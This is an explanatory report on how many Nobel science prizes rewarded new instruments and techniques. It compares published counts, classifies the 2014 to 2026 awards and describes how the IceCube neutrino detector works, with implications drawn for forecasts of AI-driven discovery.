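# How much Nobel-winning science came from new instruments and techniques, and what that implies for forecasts of AI discovery

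## What counts as a Nobel Prize for an instrument or technique?

The Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine are yearly awards for scientific work, first given in 1901. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences picks the winners in physics and chemistry, and the Nobel Assembly at the Karolinska Institute picks them in medicine. Each award comes with a citation, a short phrase stating what the winners, or laureates, did to earn it.

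Nobel Prizes reward different kinds of achievement. Three physicists won the 2017 physics prize for their work on the LIGO detector and the observation of gravitational waves. Two scientists won the 2020 chemistry prize for developing a gene-editing method. Roger Penrose won half of the 2020 physics prize for showing mathematically that black holes are a robust prediction of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Unlike Penrose's argument, LIGO and gene editing are new ways of measuring or changing nature. How much Nobel-winning science came from new tools?

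The proportions matter for forecasting AI discovery because software can reason over existing results far more cheaply than anyone can build a detector. If most prizes depended on new tools, the arrival of AI that makes Nobel-level discoveries (findings as important as those that win the science prizes) may depend on how fast people or machines can build and run equipment. That limit may not apply if many prizes came from reasoning alone.

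An instrument is a physical device that detects, measures or images something, such as a telescope or an electron microscope. A research technique, such as gene editing, is a repeatable procedure that other researchers use to measure, make or manipulate things, with or without a special device. The word "tool" covers both.

### The wording of Nobel's will

In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel described the winning work differently for each scientific field. The physics prize was for "the most important discovery or invention", the chemistry prize for "the most important chemical discovery or improvement", and the medicine prize only for "the most important discovery". The prize-giving bodies work from the will and the Nobel Foundation's statutes of 1900, according to Lindsten and Ringertz's account of the medicine prize.

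Because the will includes the word "invention", the Academy can reward a device outright. Its whole citation for the 1960 physics prize is "for the invention of the bubble chamber", a vessel of liquid in which charged particles leave visible trails. The invention doesn't have to serve science. The Academy gave the 1912 physics prize for automatic regulators used with the gas supply of lighthouses and buoys.

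"Improvement" is a looser word that easily covers better ways of making or analysing substances. No chemistry citation from 1901 to 2026 contains Nobel's word. The Academy tends to write "development" instead, as it did for cryo-electron microscopy in 2017.

The influence of Nobel's will on the wording of prizes is clearest in medicine. *Awarding the Nobel prize* explains that the Nobel Assembly gives the prize for a discovery, not for a lifetime's achievement. The eligibility rules in *Nomination and selection of medicine laureates* add that the discovery should have changed the scientific paradigm and be of great benefit to humankind. A prize for inventing a technique therefore has to be worded as a prize for a discovery. In 2003 the Assembly honoured two pioneers of magnetic resonance imaging, the hospital scanning method, for "discoveries concerning" it. In 2007 three scientists who had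 worked out how to alter chosen genes in mice won for discovering the "principles" of doing so.

The latest case is the 2026 prize in physiology or medicine, which the Nobel Assembly awarded to three scientists "for their discoveries concerning light-gated ion channels and optogenetics" (*The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*, 2026). Light-gated ion channels are proteins that let charged particles cross a cell's membrane when light strikes them. Optogenetics is the technique of putting such proteins into nerve cells so that researchers can control the cells with light. Scripps News, writing for a general audience, described the winners' work as having led to a tool (*Nobel medicine prize goes to 3 scientists for shining light on brain activity*, 2026).

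The will plainly governs the phrasing of citations in medicine, but its effect on who wins is harder to tell and could be large or close to nothing. Citations exist only for winners, so they can't show whether the Assembly passed over a technique because it was not a discovery. The Assembly has also sometimes dropped the formula, giving the 1979 prize for the "development" of computer assisted tomography, the X-ray scanning method, and the 2010 prize for the "development" of in vitro fertilization.

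Nobel also wanted to reward work from "the preceding year", which the committees rarely manage. They must make sure that other scientists have tested and accepted the work, and original work is seldom accepted at once, according to The Scientist's *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes*. Scientific American's *How Does Sharing a Nobel Prize Work?* calculated an average gap of 20 years between the key research and the prize for 1901 to 2023. The delay probably suits techniques, since their value depends on what other people do with them, but it varies widely. Ernst Ruska developed the first electron microscope in 1933 and won in 1986. He shared that prize with the developers of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which was then five years old.

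### Counting words in the citations

The committees use words like "invention", "method" and "discovery" in their citations, so counting these words seems an easy way to measure the share of prizes given for tools. In *Words for Nobel Prizes*, Morán-Mirabal and Rosu (2002) counted 21 nouns and 5 adjectives in the physics and chemistry citations from 1901 to 2001, splitting the period at 1950. They wanted to see how closely the committees had kept to "discovery or invention", which they mistakenly thought was the wording of Nobel's will for physics, chemistry and medicine. They left out medicine because only four of its awards after 1918 lacked the word "discovery" or "discoveries".

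| Word in the citation | Physics, to 1950 | Physics, after 1950 | Chemistry, to 1950 | Chemistry, after 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discovery, discoveries | 30 | 33 | 12 | 10 |
| invention | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| method | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| development | 5 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| theory, theories | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| work | 7 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

In the prize citations, "discovery" and its plural outnumber "invention" by 63 to 11 in physics and by 22 to 5 in chemistry. In chemistry, "development" rose from 2 appearances up to 1950 to 14 afterwards, and "method" rose from 5 to 10, while the number of years with an award rose only from 42 to 51. The Academy may have turned towards rewarding ways of doing things, or its house style may have changed. Some of the change is surely stylistic, since "recognition" and "service", which were common in the early citations, disappear completely after 1950 in both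 fields.

The bigger problem is that a citation's wording doesn't reliably show whether the prize was for a research tool. Two of the eleven physics citations that use "invention" are for the lighthouse regulator and the integrated circuit (2000), neither of which is a research tool. The 1986 citation for the electron microscope uses "design" instead. In medicine, the 1979 citation for CT scanning uses "development", while the 2003 citation for MRI uses "discoveries". A count of tools therefore has to go by what each prize rewarded, whichever noun the citation uses.

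### Four classes of prize

A tool prize is one awarded for the tool itself, as stated in its citation. Donald Glaser's 1960 award for the bubble chamber is a clear example.

Eight years later Luis Alvarez won the physics prize for discoveries he made with the same kind of instrument. He had developed the technique of using a bubble chamber filled with liquid hydrogen, and with it had found a large number of resonance states, which are extremely short-lived particles. The Academy cited the particles as the achievement and the technique as what made it possible. This is an own-tool discovery, meaning a prize for a finding that the laureates made with a tool they had built or substantially improved.

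In a borrowed-tool discovery, the finding comes from new experiments or observations using tools that other people had built. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won the 2005 medicine prize for discovering the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and its role in stomach ulcers. They worked with tissue samples, microscopes and bacterial cultures, all of which hospitals had used for decades.

A reasoning prize is for theory, or for a conclusion drawn from existing data. The category depends on what the laureates did, so it includes theories that others needed an instrument to confirm. For example, the 1979 physics prize went to three theorists for their part in unifying the weak and electromagnetic forces, and the citation includes their prediction of an effect called the weak neutral current. Experimenters had confirmed the effect in 1973, using a giant bubble chamber at the European laboratory CERN,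 but this is still a reasoning prize because the laureates did the theory.

The Academy sometimes rewards a tool and a finding in the same citation. For LIGO it cited "decisive contributions to the LIGO detector and the observation of gravitational waves". It used nearly the same wording in 2026 for Francis Halzen and IceCube, a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice fitted with light sensors to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Mark Pearce, who chairs the physics committee, called IceCube "a fantastic instrument" in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). Such awards count as tool prizes because the tool is part of what the Academy rewarded. A stricter reader could class them as own-tool discoveries instead, and moving two whole physics prizes would visibly change a count that covers only a dozen or so recent years.

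A narrow count includes only prizes awarded for a tool itself, and anyone can compile one from the list of citations. A broad count adds discoveries that depended on tools. It takes more research, because you can seldom tell from a citation who built the equipment or how much the winners changed it. Broad counts can also differ between authors. One may include only discoveries that winners made with their own tools, while another may add those made with borrowed tools, which brings in nearly every experimental prize.

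### Three hard cases

The 2019 chemistry prize, for the development of lithium-ion batteries, counts as a borrowed-tool discovery. The battery is a product and not a research tool, because scientists use it for power, as everyone else does, and not to measure, make or manipulate what they study. The winners developed it by testing electrode materials with laboratory equipment that others had built. "Discovery" is an awkward word for a battery, but the class is meant to record what the winners needed to do the work, and they did not need a new instrument. A product can also be a research tool. Half of the 2009 physics prize was for the CCD sensor, an imaging chip that went into both consumer cameras and telescopes, and it counts as an instrument.

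Click chemistry, which shared the 2022 chemistry citation with bioorthogonal chemistry, is harder to classify. It is a family of fast, dependable reactions for joining molecular pieces, and it doesn't measure anything. It still fits the definition of a research technique because other researchers use it to make things, so the award counts as a tool prize. Bioorthogonal chemistry comes close to measurement, since biologists use its reactions to label and track molecules inside living cells without disturbing the cells. Whether methods for making molecules count as tools matters a lot in chemistry. Limiting "tool" to measuring and imaging would also exclude the prizes for organocatalysis (2021), palladium-catalysed coupling (2010) and metathesis (2005).

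The 2026 chemistry prize counts as a prize for a discovery, even though it concerns making molecules and the reactions have been useful to drug makers. Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai won it for work on reactions whose products come in two mirror-image forms. Kagan found a way to get a larger excess of one form than chemists had thought possible, and Soai eventually presented a reaction that gave only one. Heiner Linke, chair of the chemistry committee, called the reactions "spectacular" in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026). The citation, however, is for "the discovery of non-linear effects and autocatalysis", which are phenomena rather than techniques.

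Computational methods can also be tools, even though they give researchers answers without touching the thing they study. John Pople's half of the 1998 chemistry prize was for computational methods in quantum chemistry, which count as a tool because other chemists run them on their own molecules. Walter Kohn's half was a reasoning prize according to its citation, which was for density-functional theory. But chemists now run calculations based on the theory so routinely that both halves could fairly be called tools.

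The 2024 chemistry prize is an even closer call. Half of it went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI company Google DeepMind for protein structure prediction. Their program, AlphaFold, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned to do this from structures that other laboratories had already measured. AlphaFold counts as a tool because biologists run it on their own proteins and use the answer much as they would use a measurement. But it is unusual for a research tool to be made mostly from existing data, and the work could also accurately be described as a conclusion from that data.

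### Split prizes

The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow a committee to divide a prize equally between two works, and to name up to three people in all. Scientific American lists the five arrangements that result: one work with one, two or three laureates, and two works with either one laureate each or one and two. A separately cited work is therefore worth either a whole award or half of one, and each distinct contribution counts as that fraction of the year's award. To get the share of a class, one adds up its fractions and divides by the number of awards:

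$$\text{share of a class} = \frac{\text{sum of the fractions in that class}}{\text{number of awards}}$$

Penrose's argument won half of the 2020 physics prize, which counts as half a prize for reasoning. Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez, who led separate teams, shared the other half for discovering a supermassive compact object at the centre of our galaxy. Each received a quarter of the money, but their work counts once, as half a prize for discovery.

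Counting laureates instead of works would often give different numbers, because many prizes are shared. Up to 2023, the physics prize had two or three winners in 70 of the 117 years in which the Academy awarded it. In 1977, Rosalyn Yalow received half the medicine prize for developing radioimmunoassays, a technique for measuring minute amounts of hormone, while Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally shared the other half for discoveries about hormones that the brain produces. That award counts as half a tool prize in a tally of works, a third of one in a tally of laureates, and a whole one in a tally of every award that includes a tool.

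The Academy sometimes separates the contributions within a single citation. In 1974 it honoured Martin Ryle and Antony Hewish together for research in radio astrophysics, but cited Ryle for observations and inventions, in particular a technique for combining radio telescopes, and Hewish for a decisive role in the discovery of pulsars. Each contribution therefore counts as half an award. Ryle's is a tool prize, and Hewish's is an own-tool discovery because he had designed the radio telescope that detected the pulsars. Where the Academy does not separate the laureates' contributions, as with LIGO, the award counts as one.

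## What shares have published studies found?

Published estimates of the share of Nobel-winning science that came from tools range from 28% to 100%. The low figures come from counts that are narrow or close to it. The high ones come from authors who treated nearly every experiment as a matter of method, or who counted mathematics as a tool. The middle figures, 53% and 58%, add discoveries that the winners made with tools of their own. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things, and the narrow counts agree fairly well.

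### Method or theory, 1991 to 2011

In *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012), the psychologist Anthony Greenwald used press releases to classify the science Nobels of 1991 to 2011 as contributions to method or theory. He counted a divided prize as two contributions, for a total of 77, and counted two ambiguous medicine awards as half method and half theory. Method accounted for 63 of the 77 contributions, or 82%. The share was 71% in physics (20 of 28), 85% in chemistry (22 of 26) and 91% in medicine (21 of 23).

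The 82% includes much more than tools, because Greenwald used only two classes and had to put almost everything that was not theory under method. That class includes Martin Perl's discovery of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, and Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. Shechtman saw the first quasicrystal in an electron microscope in 1982, about half a century after Ernst Ruska built the first such microscope. The integrated circuit, which is a product, and *Helicobacter pylori*, which is a bacterium, also count as method. In a separate list of prizes for psychological research, Greenwald put Konrad Lorenz's observations of imprinting, the way young animals attach themselves to a parent, under method as well.

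Some of the theory classifications are also odd. Charles Kao won half of the 2009 physics prize for work on optical fibres, and Greenwald classed it as theory because the press release stressed Kao's careful calculations. The theorist Robert Laughlin shared the 1998 physics prize with two experimenters whose result he had explained, and Greenwald classed that whole award as method. These errors shift the theory share in opposite directions, so 18% is probably not far off for those years.

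Greenwald also recorded whether the winners had created their method or used an existing one, which is much more useful here. He judged that 18.33 of the 63 method awards relied on existing methods. (The odd third comes from the 2000 medicine prize, where he thought that one of the three winners had done so.) Taking these away leaves the awards for which the winners had made something new:

$$\frac{63 - 18.33}{77} = \frac{44.67}{77} \approx 58\%$$

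| | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contributions | 28 | 26 | 23 | 77 |
| Method | 20 | 22 | 21 | 63 |
| Method, but an existing one | 3 | 4 | 11.33 | 18.33 |
| New method | 17 | 18 | 9.67 | 44.67 |
| New method as a share of all contributions | 61% | 69% | 42% | 58% |

Medicine's share drops the most, from 91% to 42%, because so many of its winners made their discoveries with standard laboratory methods. The press releases mention no newly created method in the discovery of HIV, the work on telomeres (the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes), or either half of the 2011 prize, awarded for work on the immune system.

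The 58% roughly combines tool prizes and own-tool discoveries, but the count is generous. Greenwald did not mark the 2009 chemistry prize, for the structure of the cell's protein-making machinery, as a use of an existing method, although all three winners had used X-ray crystallography, for which William and Lawrence Bragg won the physics prize in 1915. He also counted choosing a new model organism, such as baker's yeast for studying cell division, as inventing a method. His new methods include in vitro fertilization and the integrated circuit, which are not research tools. He was occasionally too strict. He thought that Frederick Reines had detected the neutrino with an existing method, although Reines and his colleague Clyde Cowan had built unusually large detectors for the purpose. On balance, the true figure for these years is probably below 58%.

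### Krauss's 533 Nobel discoveries

The largest data set comes from Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) analyses 761 major discoveries. Of these, 533 won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, and the other 228 came from seven books that list the greatest scientists and their discoveries. For each discovery, Krauss read the main publication (the prize-winning paper, for laureates) and noted how the researchers had done the work. The Nobel discoveries include those that won the economics prize, which Sweden's central bank added in 1968.

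Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, classed 149 of the 533 (28%) as "method discoveries". To qualify, a technique or instrument had to extend what people can observe, measure or analyse, and had to be general-purpose, so that researchers could use it on different questions. Krauss left out theoretical frameworks.

That is close to a narrow count, but Krauss did not always follow the citations. He treats Max von Laue's 1914 physics prize as an award for a tool, X-ray diffraction, when the citation is for discovering that crystals diffract X-rays. He also has Theodor Svedberg winning the 1926 chemistry prize for the centrifuge, but that citation is for work on "disperse systems", which are mixtures of fine particles in another substance, and doesn't mention a centrifuge. Both men did give other scientists an important tool, and Krauss considers both tools among the ten most important. But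 if later usefulness is the test, a great many discoveries would count as tools. Following the citations more strictly might lower the 28% a little.

Krauss (2026) argues in *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* that new tools trigger major breakthroughs, so he had good reason to prefer a high figure. His narrow figure is nevertheless the lowest published, which makes it easier to believe.

Krauss also divided the Nobel discoveries by where the tool came from. According to AcademicJobs, a careers site for universities, the tool was itself the discovery in 28% of cases. The discoverers built the tool they used in another 25%, and adopted someone else's in the remaining 47%. The 28% matches the 149 such discoveries in Krauss's own paper. The 25% and 47% come only from the careers site, whose account is more enthusiastic than critical, so they are provisional. If they are right, tool prizes and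 own-tool discoveries account for 53% of the total, not far from the 58% in Greenwald's sample.

The three shares add up to 100%, with no separate class for theory. Krauss describes the 384 discoveries outside the 28% as "experimental and theoretical breakthroughs", so the theorists must be among those who built a tool or those who adopted one. This is possible because Krauss, in the 2024 paper, counts mathematics and statistics as tools alongside lasers and centrifuges. On that definition, every Nobel discovery used a tool. Roger Penrose's proof about black holes, for example, involved no observation or experiment, but it presumably counts as a discovery made with an adopted tool because other people had developed most of the mathematics it used.

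This probably inflates the 47% considerably. If theory made up 18% of Krauss's sample, as it did of Greenwald's, and nearly all the theorists had borrowed their mathematics, then borrowed-tool discoveries outside theory would be about 29% of the total (47 minus 18). Theory's share could be higher than 18%, since the sample includes economics, or lower.

Krauss found that 5% of the Nobel discoveries used neither observation nor experiment, but that figure is surely too low as a measure of theory's share. For example, he lists the explanation of how stars produce energy as work that used both. Hans Bethe won the 1967 physics prize for that explanation, and the citation describes it as a contribution to "the theory of nuclear reactions".

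Krauss's 2024 paper mainly examines how often great discoveries used all three parts of the scientific method as textbooks commonly describe it, which are observation, experiment and hypothesis testing. Among discoveries since 1900, with or without a Nobel Prize, 25% lacked at least one of the three. Experiment was missing from 23%, a tested hypothesis from 17% and observation from 6%, and many of these discoveries lacked more than one.

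The 25% includes discoveries such as pulsars and the accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers made by observing with telescopes rather than experimenting, so it is not the share that came from reasoning alone. Krauss concluded that none of the discoveries, including those in the 25%, could have been made without tools.

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The rise of methods-driven science*, found that papers about methods rose from 20% of natural science papers in 1980 to 40% in 2019. The 28% falls within that range, so methods seem to be about as common among Nobel discoveries as in ordinary research. The comparison is rough, because the prizes go back to 1901 and mostly reward work done long before the award. Still, the 28% alone is not evidence that making a tool gives a scientist a better chance of a prize than other kinds of work.

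### Three counts of physics prizes

More studies have classified Nobel prizes in physics than in the other sciences. Three did so for purposes that had little to do with promoting tools, which makes them a useful check on Greenwald and Krauss.

Gingras and Wallace (2008) sorted the physics laureates of 1941 to 2000 by whether their work was mainly experimental or mainly theoretical, as part of a citation study titled *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*. They counted 67 experimenters (58%) and 49 theorists (42%). These percentages are shares of laureates, not of contributions.

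The balance shifted sharply over the period.

| | 1941–50 | 1951–60 | 1961–70 | 1971–80 | 1981–90 | 1991–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 5 | 13 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| Theoretical | 3 | 7 | 15 | 17 | 3 | 4 |

A few of these numbers look wrong. The table lists only eight experimenters for 1971–80, but at least eleven winners in that decade were honoured for experiments, observations or inventions, among them Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe. For 1961–70 it lists three, but there should be at least four. Correcting just these two counts would lower the theorists' share of the whole period from 42% to 39%. Experimenters would still go from a minority of the winners in the 1960s and 1970s to 38 of the 45 places between 1981 and 2000.

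Gingras and Wallace link the many theorists among the winners of the earlier decades to the new theories of particle physics, and the many experimenters among later winners to a lack of comparable upheavals. Whatever the cause, a count that covers only two decades can easily fall in an unusual period for physics. Greenwald's period begins in 1991, when experimenters were winning many of the physics prizes.

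They also found that theorists were cited more than experimenters. They scored each winner out of 500 based on how highly the winner ranked among the most-cited physicists just before the prize. The theorists averaged 234 and the experimenters 61. They suggest this is partly because the committee wants a discovery, and experiments must almost always have confirmed a theory before its author can win. If citations reflect influence, the prizes understate how much theory has mattered in physics.

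The experimental share sets an upper limit on the share due to tools but doesn't show who made them. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) is more helpful on that question. To test the historian Thomas Kuhn's ideas about discovery against the physics prizes of 1972 to 2024, the philosopher Samuel Schindler separated the awards for finding a new kind of thing in nature, or a new property of one, from the rest. The 53 prizes contained 71 separately cited contributions. He classed 33 as discoveries of this sort, 27 as instrumental inventions, 10 as general contributions to theory and one as modelling.

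The 27 inventions are 38% of the total. Of the 33 discoveries, 21 went to experimenters, 8 to theorists and 4 to both. The following breakdown of half a century of physics groups the theorists' discoveries with the general theory and the modelling.

| Physics, 1972–2024 | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and other inventions | 27 | 38% |
| Discoveries by experimenters | 21 | 30% |
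| Theory and modelling | 19 | 27% |
| Discoveries credited to both | 4 | 6% |

Schindler counts more than research tools as inventions. His list of discoveries leaves out the years in which the Academy honoured the integrated circuit, fast semiconductor components, optical fibres and the blue light-emitting diode, so he must have classed these products as inventions. Without those four, the share falls to 32%. By the same reasoning, he must have classed graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as an invention, though most people would call it a discovery.

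The most recent count comes from *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (Wells, 2026). James Wells, a physicist at the University of Michigan, calls the set of all theories that fit the known evidence at a given time the Polydoxon, from the Greek words for "many" and "belief". He argues that physicists win major prizes for changing this set, which they can do by adding theories, ruling theories out, or showing how existing theories are related. They can also make what he calls an enabling move, which changes nothing in the set yet but makes a large change possible. The bubble chamber and the electron microscope are examples of enabling moves.

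Wells gave one code to each of the 145 separately cited physics awards from 1901 to 2025. Adding up the codes gives 43 enabling moves, or 30%. He coded another 9 awards as engineering, a category he reserves for inventions, such as the transistor, that changed society more than they changed physics. The enabling share was 15% before 1940 (6 of 39 awards), 42% from 1940 to 1969 (13 of 31) and 32% from 1970 on (24 of 75).

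Wells's count of enabling moves differs slightly from a count of tools. He includes LIGO mainly because it showed that a new way of testing theories was ready for use. Physicists fully expected gravitational waves to exist, so finding them ruled out few theories. He includes the 1984 prize for finding the W and Z particles for a similar reason. He codes the CCD imaging chip as engineering in his full list, although he gives it as an example of an enabling move in the text. He does the same with the semiconductor components honoured in 2000. Counting both as enabling moves would raise the share only to 31%. ChatGPT-5.5 helped him prepare the preliminary codes, which may explain the inconsistency, though he says he checked and corrected them all himself.

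Of the 71 awards from 1972 to 2024, the years both men covered, Wells classes 22 as enabling moves and 5 as engineering, for a total of 27. Schindler also counts 27 inventions. The match is partly luck, because the two sets of awards differ. Schindler counts LIGO, the W and Z particles, the detection of cosmic neutrinos and the creation of a new state of matter called a Bose–Einstein condensate as discoveries, while Wells counts all four as enabling moves. Schindler must therefore count as inventions at least four awards that Wells classes as neither enabling moves nor engineering, and graphene is one of them. They disagree on at least eight awards, about one in ten, but still reach the same share, which makes the overall figure more reliable than the class of any single prize.

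### The same awards under different rules

Greenwald and Wells both classified the 28 physics contributions of 1991 to 2011, so comparing their results shows how much the definitions matter. Greenwald counted 20 of the 28 as methods (71%), including 17 new ones (61% of the 28). Wells counted seven as enabling moves (25%), all of which Greenwald classed as methods. Wells coded three of the other 13 methods as engineering and ten as contributions that added theories or ruled them out. The ten include the tau lepton, graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Most of the gap therefore comes from experimental discoveries, which Greenwald's two-class scheme could only count as methods.

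The narrow share is the best supported of the published results, at about three in ten for all fields since 1901, for physics since 1901, and for physics since 1972 without the products. The physics figures can't be applied to chemistry and medicine, though, and Greenwald's recount suggests that one of those fields has a higher share than physics and the other a lower one. The broad share is much less certain. It rises from just over half to 100% as authors add borrowed equipment and then mathematics, and the 53% figure depends on a second-hand report.

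The 82% and 100% figures are the least informative ones for a forecaster. An AI system that reasoned with known mathematics or ordered a routine experiment from an existing laboratory would be using a tool in Krauss's sense, but it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to invent an instrument.

| Count | Sample | What it takes in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss, method discoveries | 533 Nobel discoveries, 1901–2022, including economics | General-purpose techniques and instruments | 28% |
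| Wells, enabling moves | 145 physics awards, 1901–2025 | Tools, and some discoveries that opened a new way of testing theories | 30% |
| Schindler, inventions | 71 physics contributions, 1972–2024 | Tools, products and a few experimental findings | 38% |
| Krauss's split, as reported by AcademicJobs | The same 533 discoveries | Tools, and discoveries made with tools the winners built | 53% |
| Greenwald, new methods only | 77 contributions in three sciences, 1991–2011 | Tools, products, and discoveries made with methods he judged to be new | 58% |
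| Gingras and Wallace, experimental work | 116 physics laureates, 1941–2000 | All experimental work, whoever made the tools | 58% |
| Greenwald, all methods | The same 77 contributions | Nearly everything except theory | 82% |
| Krauss, any use of a tool | The same 533 discoveries | Everything, because mathematics counts as a tool | 100% |

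## What does a prize-by-prize count from 2014 to 2026 show?

A third of the science Nobels from 2014 to 2026 (13 of 39) were for new tools. The share drops to 14% if only measurement tools are counted, and rises to 44% if discoveries that laureates made with their own tools are also included. These figures come from a new classification of the official citations. The tables below give the class of every award, so readers who disagree with a choice can change it and recount.

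The tool prizes fall into two groups. Measuring tools, such as microscopes, detect, measure or image something. Other tools change, make or calculate something, and include gene editing, catalysis, computer programs and directed evolution, a way of breeding better enzymes in the laboratory. Each row of this table includes everything in the row above it, and ½ means half of a divided prize.

| | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine | All |
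|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tools | 3½ (27%) | 2 (15%) | 0 | 5½ (14%) |
| All tools | 5 (38%) | 7 (54%) | 1 (8%) | 13 (33%) |
| All tools and own-tool discoveries | 8 (62%) | 7 (54%) | 2 (15%) | 17 (44%) |

Of the other 22 awards, 19 were for discoveries made with borrowed tools and 3 were for reasoning. With only 13 awards in each field, one prize changes a field's share by about eight percentage points, so small differences between fields mean little.

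The 33% is close to the narrow counts by Krauss (28%) and Wells (30%), which cover more than a century. The 44% is well below the 58% in Greenwald's sample, which includes some products. Adding the five products and materials for which physics and chemistry prizes have been awarded since 2014 would raise the 44% to 56%.

### Physics

| Year | Work rewarded | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Efficient blue light-emitting diodes | Borrowed-tool discovery (product) |
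| 2015 | Neutrino oscillations, which show that neutrinos have mass | Own-tool discovery |
| 2016 | Theory of topological phases of matter | Reasoning |
| 2017 | LIGO detector and gravitational waves | Measuring tool |
| 2018 | ½ optical tweezers; ½ intense, ultra-short laser pulses | ½ measuring tool; ½ other tool |
| 2019 | ½ theory of cosmology; ½ a planet orbiting a Sun-like star | ½ reasoning; ½ own-tool discovery |
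| 2020 | ½ black holes as a prediction of relativity; ½ the compact object at our galaxy's centre | ½ reasoning; ½ own-tool discovery |
| 2021 | ½ modelling of Earth's climate; ½ disorder in physical systems | Reasoning |
| 2022 | Experiments with entangled photons | Own-tool discovery |
| 2023 | Attosecond pulses of light for studying electrons | Measuring tool |
| 2024 | Foundations of machine learning with neural networks | Other tool |
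| 2025 | Quantum tunnelling in an electric circuit | Borrowed-tool discovery |
| 2026 | IceCube and high-energy cosmic neutrinos | Measuring tool |

In physics, the hardest distinction to make is between laureates' own tools and borrowed ones, because most experimenters build some of their equipment. A device counts as the laureate's own in the tables if the laureate's team built it. Takaaki Kajita and Arthur McDonald (2015) used huge underground detectors that their collaborations had built. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz (2019) found their planet with a spectrograph that Mayor had helped to develop. Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez (2020) both improved ways of removing atmospheric blur from telescope images. Alain Aspect, one of the three winners in 2022, built a switch that changed the measurement settings while the photons were in flight.

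The 2025 physics prize is harder to classify. John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis won it for showing that an electric circuit can undergo quantum tunnelling, in which a system passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb over. The award counts as a borrowed-tool discovery because the circuit they built was the object of their study. It may later look more like a tool prize. WBHM's *The Nobel Prize for physics is awarded* quotes Clarke describing the discovery as in some ways the basis of quantum computing.

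### How IceCube turns ice into a detector

Francis Halzen won in 2026 for "decisive contributions to the IceCube Neutrino Observatory" and for the discovery of high-energy neutrinos "of astrophysical origin". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, such neutrinos reach Earth without changing direction or losing energy. They therefore carry information about distant, violent places that astronomers can't get any other way. But they almost never hit anything, so detecting even a few takes an enormous amount of material.

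*Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) traces the idea of detecting neutrinos in natural water or ice to the Russian physicist Moisey Markov in the early 1960s. Halzen came to it in the late 1980s, when he learned that Soviet researchers planned to look for radio signals from neutrinos in the ice at Vostok, an Antarctic station, according to *Soviet contributions to neutrino astrophysics* (2026). He and two colleagues realised that this method would work only for neutrinos of discouragingly high energy, so he asked whether sensors in the ice could pick up flashes of light instead. In 1988 he and John Learned published the proposal, with a sketch of light sensors in holes at the South Pole. Halzen is a theorist, and *Towards High-Energy Neutrino Astronomy* (2012) reports that other physicists did the first tests in ice.

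Halzen and Kelley (2024) estimate in *Transforming Antarctic Ice into a Cherenkov Neutrino Detector* that about one in a million of the neutrinos passing through IceCube hits the ice. The collision throws out charged particles that move faster than light does in ice and give off a faint blue glow called Cherenkov radiation. The glow reaches some of the 5,160 sensors, which hang on 86 cables between 1,450 and 2,450 metres down. Each sensor is a glass sphere containing a photomultiplier, a tube in which a single particle of light can knock an electron loose. A series of charged plates then multiplies that electron into about ten million, enough for ordinary electronics to record.

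A small computer in the sensor records the time of each signal to within about two nanoseconds, in which light travels less than half a metre through ice. Researchers compare the times from different sensors to work out the particle's direction, to within 0.3 degrees for the best tracks. They estimate its energy from the amount of light.

IceCube's predecessor, AMANDA, failed at first because of air bubbles in the ice. In the Antarctic summer of 1993–94, the team installed four strings of 20 sensors at depths of 800 to 1,000 metres, according to *The Development of Detectors of High Energy Neutrinos and Cosmic Rays* (2026). The ice there still held bubbles about a twentieth of a millimetre wide. These scattered the light within half a metre, which spoiled the timing, according to *IceCube* (2010). The bubbles disappear below 1,350 metres, so the team put later sensors deeper. By 2000 AMANDA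 had 677 sensors and was recording about 1,000 neutrinos a year, but it was too small to pick out the rare cosmic ones.

For the IceCube neutrino detector, a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed a drill that uses water at 88 °C to melt a hole 2.5 kilometres deep in less than 30 hours. The crew then had about 30 more hours to lower a cable with 60 sensors before the hole refroze. They installed the first sensors in 2004–05 and finished in 2011. Nobody could be sure that the detector would find anything. Halzen and Kelley note that physicists have still not detected one supposedly guaranteed supply of cosmic neutrinos.

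IceCube also detects more than 100,000 neutrinos a year from Earth's own atmosphere, so the researchers looked for ones too energetic for the atmosphere to explain. *Evidence for High-Energy Extraterrestrial Neutrinos at the IceCube Detector* (2013) reported 28 candidates from two years of data, with a significance of four standard deviations. The atmosphere alone would produce such a result less than once in ten thousand tries. *Observation of High-Energy Astrophysical Neutrinos in Three Years of IceCube Data* (2014) added a third year, which brought the total to 37 candidates and the significance to 5.7 standard deviations, above the five that particle physicists usually require for a discovery.

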